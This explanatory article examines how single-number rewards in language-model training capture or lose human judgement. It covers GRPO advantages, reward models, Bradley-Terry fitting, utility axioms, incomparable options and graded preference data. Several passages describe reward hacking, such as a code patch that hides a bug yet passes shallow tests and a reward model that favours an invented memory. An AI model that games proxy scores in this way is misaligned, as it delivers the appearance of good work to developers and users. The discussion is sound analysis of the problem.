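# When one reward number captures a judgement and when it loses it

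## What is a scalar reward, and what judgement does it stand for?

A scalar reward is a single number, rather than a list of numbers, that a training program assigns to an AI model's output. The model learns to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes its own answers and changes according to their scores. Earlier in training, the model learned to continue text that people had written. Rewards let developers train it towards good answers that nobody has written down for it to copy.

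The reward stands for the judgement that a competent person or group would make of how good the output is, including their reasons. An engineer who reviews a colleague's code usually has a lot to say about it, but the training program receives only a number, such as 0, 1 or 6.4. How much of the judgement is preserved depends partly on how training uses that number.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains how this term applies to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. An answer is a sequence of these actions, and in the simplest arrangement the reward arrives only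 after the last one. Some developers reward each step of the reasoning, or even each token, but each reward is still a single number.

Suppose the prompt is a maths question. The policy writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program or another model scores each answer. The training program then adjusts the policy to make the tokens of the better-scoring answers slightly more probable and those of the worse-scoring answers slightly less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced a widely used form of this procedure, sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. One pass through those questions yields about nine million answers. Nobody can read them all, so the practical reason for using a numerical score is that a machine can produce it.

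"Better-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the standard from the group of answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. If only one of four answers is right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures follow the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning that averages the squared deviations over all four answers. Some training code divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead, which gives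 advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. The update is multiplied by the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and its size determines how strong the change is.

The same arithmetic on other groups shows how little of the original number is left by the time the policy changes.

| Rewards of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
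| 101, 100, 100, 100 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The update sees only relative scores. A reward of 1 earns a strong push when the other answers failed, a weak one when most of them passed, and none at all when they all did. Four right answers and four wrong ones teach the policy the same thing, namely nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) spells out the consequence: when most answers in a group share a score, the group contributes almost nothing to learning, however many of them were wrong. The row with 0.51 in it is less comfortable. If a grader puts one answer a hundredth of a point above the rest, perhaps by accident, the policy moves about as far as it would for one correct answer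 among three mistakes. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, to avoid dividing by zero, and this softens the effect only slightly.)

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each score with the reward predicted by a second model, often about as large as the policy. Its updates therefore also depend on whether scores are better or worse than expected. Both methods limit the reward's influence by capping how far one update can move the policy and, commonly, by adding a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

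When the reward covers the whole answer, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. If a letter has a good opening and a clumsy ending, the update pushes the probability of both up or both down.

### Where the number comes from

Some scores come from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or runs code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). People exercise judgement beforehand, when they supply the reference answer or write the tests and so decide what counts as a pass.

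Where no such check exists, developers can train a separate model to predict which outputs people would prefer. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. The resulting reward model can give any text a score. Training a policy on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge some thousands of examples, and the reward model applies what it learned from them to millions more.

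Developers can also ask an existing language model to do the grading. This judge model may get only an instruction to rate the answer, or it may get a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to mark one by one. The training program usually combines the separate marks into one number. The categories overlap a little, since a language model that compares an answer with a reference solution is also a verifier.

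Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that whether a task needs a learned grader depends on which evaluation procedure is available, not on a fixed border between subjects. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used maths questions with known answers but still trained a reward model, with labels based on whether answers were correct. The reward model could give graded scores, whereas a check gives only a pass or a failure. Conversely, a program can check some features of writing, such as the number of words in a personal letter.

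Yang and colleagues also warn that scores from reward models and judge models "remain proxies for the intended objective". A proxy score is the number that training increases, as distinct from the judgement behind it. A set of tests is also a proxy, though often a much better one. The developer wants working software but rewards passed tests.

### A maths answer, a code change and a message of condolence

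Suppose a model is asked how many ways five people can sit round a circular table, counting rotations as the same arrangement. One output fixes the first person's seat, arranges the other four in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways, and answers 24. Another multiplies five people by five chairs, subtracts one "because somebody has to sit first", and also answers 24. A good judge would see that the second method is nonsense; for six people it gives 35 instead of 120. The judge might also notice that the sound solution is short and would help a student. A verifier that compares final answers gives both outputs a reward of 1. That reward records only that the answer is right, which is most of what the person asking wanted.

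The code change concerns an online shop that charges for delivery twice when a customer corrects the address during checkout. One patch removes the code that adds the second charge. Another leaves that code in place and subtracts one delivery fee from the final total whenever the address has changed. Both pass a test that corrects an address once and checks the bill, and the reward reflects only the results on cases that somebody thought to test. An experienced maintainer would also ask what happens when the customer corrects the address twice, and would expect the subtraction to confuse the next programmer who reads it.

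In the last case, a user wants to write to a colleague whose father has died. One draft has four plain sentences, mentions the father by name and offers to take over the colleague's Thursday meeting. A longer, warmer draft recalls the father's kindness and tells her the user knows exactly how she feels. A good judge would notice that the model made up the memory, since the user never mentioned meeting the father, and that claiming to know how she feels can grate on someone in grief. The judge would also want to know how close the two colleagues are, and the answer might change the verdict. A reward model might give the first draft 6.1 and the second 6.8. Those scores show which draft scored higher and by how much, but nobody can tell from them what was wrong with either draft, or for which reader.

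### When the loss matters

A scalar reward omits the judge's reasons, but that is not an objection by itself, because the policy learns from millions of scores and their pattern can convey the reasons. If a judge consistently marks down messages that claim to know how the bereaved feel, such claims become rarer, even though no single score identifies them as the fault. The bad method for seating people round a table earns 1 for five guests but 0 for six, seven or eight, so a varied set of questions will tend to weed it out. A patch that hides a fault won't be weeded out this way if the tests for other bugs are equally shallow, because hiding faults is then rewarded every time. Information missing from one score can be recovered only if it affects other scores.

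Three tests help to tell a harmless loss from a harmful one: whether the score ranks outputs as the judge would, whether the differences between scores mean anything, and whether the score stays accurate on the outputs that training later produces.

A score that ties two responses the judge would rank does less damage than one that reverses their order. A verifier that gives 1 to both the sound seating argument and the lucky one gives the policy no incentive to prefer either, but a reward model that scores the invented memory above the plain offer of help trains the policy to invent memories. A mismatch can have two causes. The judge may have a clear order that the score gets wrong, in which case better data or a better grader could fix it. Or the judge may have no settled order, because the verdict depends on how close the colleagues are and the prompt doesn't include that information. A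 more accurate reward model would not supply the missing order.

Scores can rank responses correctly and still mislead through the gaps between them. For example, if four messages of condolence score 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the group formula gives the second message an advantage of about +0.89, and the policy learns to write more like it. If the second message scored 0.1 instead, the ranking would be the same, but its advantage would be about −0.42, and the policy would learn to write less like it. The spacing of the scores alone determines whether the policy learns to imitate or avoid a decent second-best message, and people who only said which of two messages they preferred never stated that spacing. Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid this problem because there is only one gap between two possible values.

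The remaining test concerns outputs that did not exist when anyone checked the score. Pan and colleagues explain that such outputs are inevitable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so any finite training set contains almost none of them. As the policy changes, its outputs move further from that set, and the reward model must extrapolate. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter post from early 2024, gives a small example of how erratic scores can be on unfamiliar text. The writer fed a publicly available reward model a harmless sentence about walking the dog, one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, and adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.201. This was one sentence and one model, which the writer took to be much worse than those at the leading companies.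 Unfinished sentences are also an unusual thing to grade, though a policy in training will produce unusual text too.

*DeepSeekMath* allows for this, noting that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient to supervise the current policy. One version of its method keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. The danger is modest for the seating problem, because 24 remains the right answer however strangely the policy comes to write. It is greater for the condolence message. Suppose the people who compared drafts saw messages that ranged from stiff to fairly warm, and preferred the warm ones. The reward model may learn to score warmer messages higher without limit. The policy will then write messages more effusive than any those people read, and the score will keep rising even after they would have found them excessive.

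## Which judgements can one number represent without loss?

A more accurate grader could stop rewarding condolence messages once they became effusive. But it would still have to return a number, and numbers can't represent some judgements. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences numbers can represent, and reinforcement learning researchers have since extended their answer to rewards.

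### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. "Expected" means averaged over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If this proposal, called the reward hypothesis, is right, one reward number is enough for any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals it holds for.

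They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles. A policy is a gamble because it can answer the same prompt in many ways, each with some probability. Preferring one policy to another therefore means preferring one distribution of outputs to another.

A single reward number can't express preferences about things that never happen. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in what it would do in a situation that neither ever reaches, so both always earn the same reward. Similarly, a manager may want an assistant that would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. No score of the assistant's outputs can express that preference.

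### Four conditions for having a score

Bowling and colleagues start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, or axioms, which they illustrate with snacks. Completeness requires that a person offered an apple or a banana prefers one of them or is equally happy with both. "I can't compare them" is not a permitted answer. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate. (Pooling the votes of several judges can break this condition even when each judge's own ranking obeys it.)

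Independence concerns gambles. Suppose two coins both yield chocolate on heads, but on tails one yields an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires someone who prefers apples to bananas to prefer the apple coin, however likely heads is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend this in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows heads, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows tails, the apple is better.

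Continuity requires that if someone ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, there is some probability at which they would be just as happy with a gamble between the other two as with a banana for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The break-even points determine these numbers. Suppose the apple has utility 1 and the chocolate has utility 0. If the person values a guaranteed banana as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana has utility 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

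The theorem therefore gives meaning to the size of the gaps between scores, which choices between pairs of messages don't determine. A judge could decide whether a second-best condolence message deserves 0.9 or 0.1 by naming the odds at which a gamble between the best and worst drafts would be just as good as getting the second-best for certain.

Psychologists have found that people's choices break these axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and people can pursue a coherent goal badly. That reply doesn't cover judgements that break an axiom after careful reflection and involve no mistake.

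### Rewards for single steps

The four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is then the increase in utility it brings. A grader that reads a finished answer and returns one score meets this condition because it sees the whole text. Researchers call a reward Markov if it depends only on the latest step. A developer who rewards each action this way needs an extra condition, which Bowling and colleagues identify as temporal γ-indifference (γ is the Greek letter gamma).

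Suppose for now that delay doesn't reduce the value of what follows. One coin toss gives either an hour in a queue followed by a concert, or a film with no queue. Another gives either the same queue followed by the film, or the concert with no queue. The axiom requires indifference between the two tosses because each offers the queue, the concert and the film with the same chances. This means the queue must be equally unpleasant whatever comes after it.

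When delay does matter, the odds of the tosses change. For a step t and any two continuations A and B, the axiom requires indifference between these gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + γ), otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + γ), otherwise A

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts after step t. If u stands for utility, equating the two averages and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

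u(t then A) + γu(B) = u(t then B) + γu(A)

so u(t then A) − γu(A) comes out the same for every continuation A. That constant is the reward for the step, r(t), and the utility of any sequence becomes

u(t then A) = r(t) + γu(A)

This is the standard formula for discounted reward in reinforcement learning. The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward and a discount for each step represent them. They also formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

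Many sensible judgements fail the extra condition. A copy-editor may accept British or American spelling but not a mixture. "Grey" must then get a higher reward than "gray" after "colour", but a lower one after "color". A reward that depends only on the current word can't satisfy both requirements. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the instruction "always go in the same direction" as another example, because a reward that makes both going left and going right optimal also makes switching between them optimal.

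In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) found the same problem when two goals discount the future differently. In his example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Working for ever is worth 3.00 and playing for ever 1.00, but the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 3.20. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again, and it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst plan. Pitis proves that, in general, no reward on single steps can combine such goals consistently, even when each goal has such a reward of its own.

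These failures can be repaired. A single reward can capture the copy-editor's rule if the grader reads the whole document, or if the reward for each word can depend on a record of the spelling used so far. Pitis's agent needs a similar record of past play. Another repair is to use several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several rewards together can mark out any set of policies that don't act at random, apart from degenerate cases. But a longer memory doesn't help when the judge can't rank the finished outputs.

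### Options that a judge cannot rank

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. The philosopher Ruth Chang called this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out her general version, in which A and B are not equal if A is neither better nor worse than B, and an improved A is better than A but not better than B.

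The same structure occurs in writing. Suppose one condolence draft offers practical help and another recalls how the colleague used to talk about her father. A judge may find neither better. Removing a clumsy phrase improves the practical draft, but the judge may still find neither it nor the personal draft better. No scoring can match all three of these judgements. If both drafts started with the same score, say 6.0, the improved one must now score higher, say 6.1, which ranks it above the personal one. If they started with different scores, the grader had already ranked two drafts that the judge did not rank.

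A gap of a tenth of a point can do harm because GRPO magnifies small gaps within a group. If the improved draft is grouped with three copies of the personal one, the policy learns to avoid a message the judge had no objection to.

Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. Some hold that one draft is better, or that the two are equal, but people can't tell. A correct score then exists but is hard to measure. Others hold that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. On that view several scorings are equally defensible, and choosing one makes the judgement look more precise than it is. If the drafts are incomparable, with no ranking of any kind between them, no score is correct.

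Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are both highly creative, but in such different ways that neither is more creative and calling them equally creative would be false precision. Yet a comparison between them makes sense. A single number for each can't represent parity, because one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. Chang also rejects giving each draft a range, say 5 to 7, and leaving overlapping ranges unranked. *Parity, interval value, and choice* includes her mathematical proof that ranges of value can't represent parity.

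Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a scalar reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. Their examples of these problems include happiness versus justice, and a walk on the beach versus breakfast. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly objects that utility functions do not account for the possible incommensurability of human values.

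Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls values incommensurable when no common unit measures both, and options incomparable when no ranking holds between them in the respect that matters. Someone can rank a fair decision above a pleasant one without being able to say by how many units. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan attribute the exclusion of both incommensurability and incomparability to the completeness axiom, but completeness excludes only incomparability, because it requires a ranking, not a unit. Adding the other axioms supplies the unit, because break-even gambles then fix the size of every gap. According to *Three Dogmas*, researchers can go on using rewards, but should know what they give up and stay open to other ways of stating goals.

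A common reply is that the model must write something, so it has to choose anyway. That is true, and philosophers have a respectable theory to support it, which holds that an option is justified if no alternative is better. A complete ranking, such as a fixed score provides, also prevents a series of seemingly permissible choices from leaving someone worse off. Without one, someone who regards law and music as on a par might leave a musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then leave that for a slightly worse musical one, and so on.

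On that reply, though, the number records only which option someone picked, not that they judged it better. When drafts are on a par, different people pick different ones, so their messages vary. A reward model repeats one pick for everybody. Rewards on single steps can't require variety either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* uses rock, paper, scissors to explain why. If a reward makes all three moves equally good, playing rock every time is just as good as mixing them evenly.

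In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that this distortion becomes misalignment when AI systems act on it at scale. She wants models to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, and accepts that this would be expensive. Her approach would suit the condolence message, where the model could show both drafts and let the user choose, but it suits training less well because somebody still has to decide how to reward the model for each draft it shows.

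A judge who can't rank some outputs against each other may still be able to rank the policies that produce them. A policy that writes an improved version of each draft half the time seems clearly better than one that writes each original half the time, even though the improved practical draft is no better than the original personal one. The philosopher Caspar Hare describes a gamble with this structure and argues for taking the improvements. If he is right, training on average scores can still change a policy in ways the judge would endorse, even though the scores get some individual comparisons wrong.

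### Limits and absolute priorities

Some judges can rank everything and still have no score. Suppose a firm wants its support replies to be as useful as possible, provided that they average no more than 100 words. It can choose between these:

| Reply | Words | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 140 | 8 |
| Medium | 100 | 5 |
| Acknowledgement | 20 | 1 |

Full replies exceed the limit, so the firm prefers medium ones. Suppose half of all customers now get the acknowledgement. Giving the other half full replies results in an average of 80 words and a usefulness of 4.5, while giving them medium replies results in 60 words and 3. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the firm now prefers full replies. This violates independence, because adding the same share of acknowledgements to both options should not reverse the firm's preference. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on averages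 can also violate continuity. A developer can imitate the limit with a penalty per word, but the right penalty depends on what else the model is writing.

Absolute priorities break continuity alone. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together, and the judge puts avoiding serious harm strictly before everything else. Let a suggestion to ask a pharmacist score 0, a helpful detailed answer 1, and an answer that causes serious harm −W, where W is as large as the developer likes. A detailed answer with a probability p of serious harm then has an expected score of

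(1 − p) × 1 − p × W

which is above 0 whenever p is smaller than 1 ÷ (1 + W). With a penalty of 1,000, the score favours the detailed answer once the risk falls below 1 in 1,001. With a penalty of a million, it does so below 1 in 1,000,001. The judge refuses the gamble at any risk above zero, so every finite penalty gives the wrong answer somewhere.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) replaces the single score with two numbers. A safe outcome gets 0 as its first number and its usefulness as its second, and an unsafe outcome gets −1 and 0. A policy's average first number is therefore minus its probability of harm. The policy with the higher first average is preferred, and the second averages count only if the first are tied. Such rewards are called lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by first letter and then by second. Melvin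 Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence always have a lexicographic representation, though it may need more than two numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two suffice when there is one level of unacceptable harm and preferences among safe outcomes satisfy continuity. They extend the result to sequences of actions, provided that past events don't alter preferences about the future.

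Few people are as strict as this judge. A lexicographic reward ranks the smallest reduction in risk above any gain in usefulness, and two versions of a language model will rarely have exactly the same risk, so usefulness would hardly ever count. Chang gives the example of an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, without misjudging the value of a life. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which permit no trade-off may be less common in practice, and that training on them remains difficult.

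A large penalty also works over a fixed list of policies. Suppose that the policies' average usefulness differs by at most 1, and that any two different risks differ by at least 0.001. Every penalty above 1,000 then ranks the policies as the strict judge would. The same penalty may fail on a longer list, because training changes a policy's probabilities in tiny steps and can produce two versions whose risks differ by much less than 0.001. The number therefore reproduces the judge's choices among known options without representing the priority behind them.

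A huge penalty also hides smaller differences between answers in the same group during training. If four answers score 1, 0.5, 0 and −1,000, GRPO gives them advantages of about +0.579, +0.577, +0.576 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the harmful answer, but training reinforces the useful answer and the useless one almost equally. The policy can still learn the difference between those two from groups without a harmful answer.

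### When the right action is already known

Another argument for scalar rewards is that some reward will produce almost any behaviour a developer could want. One such reward gives 0 for the desired action in every situation and −1 for anything else. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward, and that a policy that never acts at random can be the only optimal one.

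To write a reward that gives every wrong action −1, someone must already know the right action in every situation, but developers use rewards to train models towards good answers that nobody has written down. The reward also penalises a small slip as much as a disastrous one. A judgement normally includes that difference, and the learner needs it while it is still working towards the best policy.

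Rewards on single steps can't always represent the rest of the ranking. In the same paper's example of a small environment with four possible policies, any reward that makes three of them equally good also makes the fourth equally good. No reward of this kind can therefore represent the ranking of a judge who thinks the three are equal and the fourth is worse, even though that ranking is complete and clear.

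## What does a reward model keep from a pairwise comparison?

Even when a single number could express a judgement, developers rarely ask the judge for that number. They usually pay annotators to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to infer the number from those choices. The resulting scores lack part of the judgement even when there is only one judge or all the judges agree, and disagreement adds other problems. The missing part was either never collected, or developers collected it and lost it when they fitted the model.

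### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each answer a positive strength p. The probability that the judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

P = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network can output negative numbers too, so developers write each strength as e^r, where e is about 2.718 and r is the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the two forms as equivalent. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives

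P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference r(A) − r(B), and its usual symbol is σ. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If a judge who sees the same two condolence drafts many times picks the plain one 70% of the time, the plain draft's lead is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. At 90% the lead is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. Leads add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A leads C by 1.69. The model then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, even if the judge would choose differently.

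To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means reducing this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the data contain ten comparisons of the same two drafts, and the plain draft won seven. If d is the plain draft's lead in reward, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which again gives a lead of about 0.85.

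Real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, as Whitfill and Slocum point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). The chosen answer has then won 100% of the comparisons between the two, so the loss keeps falling as its score lead grows, and no finite lead minimizes it. Leads stay moderate only because the network must fit many similar pairs at once and because training stops. A score difference therefore depends partly on how long training lasted.

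### What nobody asks the judge

The record of a comparison usually contains the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not the reasons for the choice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists some of what the score must then combine, including honesty, tone, format, length, taste and the annotator's culture. If the plain condolence draft wins, the cause might be its honesty or its four short sentences. Other pairs can show which, but only if they include honest long drafts and dishonest short ones.

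Many annotators also can't record a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered three degrees of preference in each direction and an option for two invalid answers. They left out ties because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences, and their guidelines instructed anyone who saw no difference except length to prefer the shorter answer. Some annotators still wrote that the answers were equal. If annotators broke ties at random, their choices would roughly cancel out over many similar pairs. A fixed rule pushes them all in the same direction, so the reward model learns from these ties that shorter is better.

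A choice also leaves out how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum compare two cases. In the first, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Judges would pick the better answer almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both winners the same large lead in score. The model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently the judge chooses.

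How consistently judges prefer one answer would match how much better they think it is if their errors were equally large in every comparison, because they would then confuse two answers more often the closer their values were. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a model in which each answer's score is a probability distribution. But judges rarely miss a spelling error, even though it matters little. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would distinguish a spelling error from dangerous advice, because a judge would accept a high risk of the first, but not the second, to gain something else.

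Whitfill and Slocum prove that collecting more choices can't solve this. Suppose one language model answers a medical prompt better and another answers a spelling prompt better. A developer who cares more about medicine and one who cares more about spelling would make the same choice on each prompt. Any training method that uses only those choices must produce the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

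### What developers collect and then discard

Sometimes annotators do record the strength of a preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The team then treated the top two levels as the same and dropped the comparisons at the other two. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a chosen and a rejected answer in this way, and keeps any ratings separately.

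Ratings of single answers have the opposite weakness. They show how good an answer is on a fixed scale but miss small differences. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4 and also compare the two answers. When both answers had the same rating, the annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

### Scores for different prompts

The loss used to train a reward model on pairwise comparisons depends only on the difference between the two scores. If two condolence drafts score 6.1 and 6.8, adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 0.7 and the loss unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that the same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. A condolence message that scores 6.8 is therefore not necessarily better than a maths answer that scores 3. On one benchmark, scores from Wang and colleagues'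 best model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

Adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy has to answer that prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this for training with a penalty on drift from a reference model, and GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's mean. Stretching the reward gaps between answers to one prompt can change which policy is best, because it makes that prompt count for more. The spelling and medical prompts need different amounts of stretching, which can't be worked out from choices alone.

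The bonus does matter to a developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score, or who takes a low average score to mean that a prompt is hard. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six publicly available reward models each select the top-scoring 30% of all the answers to 378 prompts, with four rated answers per prompt. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order of the answers to each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33, with the largest drop for a model that had learned from pairs. The scores had therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, even though the pairwise loss doesn't require it.

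They also trained small reward models to match the average rating for each prompt. The answers these models selected were rated about 0.12 points higher than those selected by models trained without the averages, even though the models trained without them ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3% for the larger size). A benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would therefore have scored the worse selector higher. A preliminary test found no benefit from training a policy on the better selection.

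### Putting the information back

Liu and colleagues proposed training on graded labels by giving each a probability. "Slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer, and a tie means 50%. The best lead in reward is then ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), about 1.10, for a slight preference and 0 for a tie. Older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model instead reserve some probability for ties, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes. Liu and colleagues object that these extensions need an extra setting and don't cover finer grades.

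In their experiment, moving from two labels to five raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, from 76.7% to 81.0%, and a small Gemma model's from 82.4% to 85.8%. But a large reward model generated the labels, and the researchers made them match the right probabilities on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's "slightly better" labels would match too. Even if they did, a label defined by how many people agree measures how consistently people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

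Wang and colleagues did use people. They collected ratings, graded preferences and written justifications for the same answers, and trained versions of one large language model on each. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Training signal | Overall | Reasoning | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 91.5 | 97.9 | 80.3 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 | 96.0 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 95.8 | 84.2 |
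| Ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 | 96.7 | 85.7 |
| Written justifications | 88.1 | 84.9 | 82.2 |

The weighting counts a strong preference up to three times as much as a slight one. With it, reward models trained on choices did about as well as those trained on ratings, and models trained on both did best. Another method, which requires the preferred response to score higher by a larger margin when the preference is stronger, did no better overall than using the choices alone. Training on the justifications did worst, though this tested only one way of using reasons, on fewer than 7,000 comparisons.

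The gains are small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. The benefit also nearly vanished when they trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy scored 52.9 when trained with weighting and 52.8 when trained without it.

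The strength labels may also have conveyed some of the reasons. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for answers that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and called for "much better" if only one answer was correct.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns what each grade means instead of fixing it in advance. It divides the possible leads into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries along with the scores. A lead below 0.5 might count as a tie, for example, and one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference. With one base model, this cut the number of RewardBench errors from 433 to 282. The wrong answer's average lead in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but the method also penalises large boundaries, so its scores may just be on a smaller scale. Compared with three other ways of using grades, it had the best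 RewardBench average in three of six combinations of base model and dataset.

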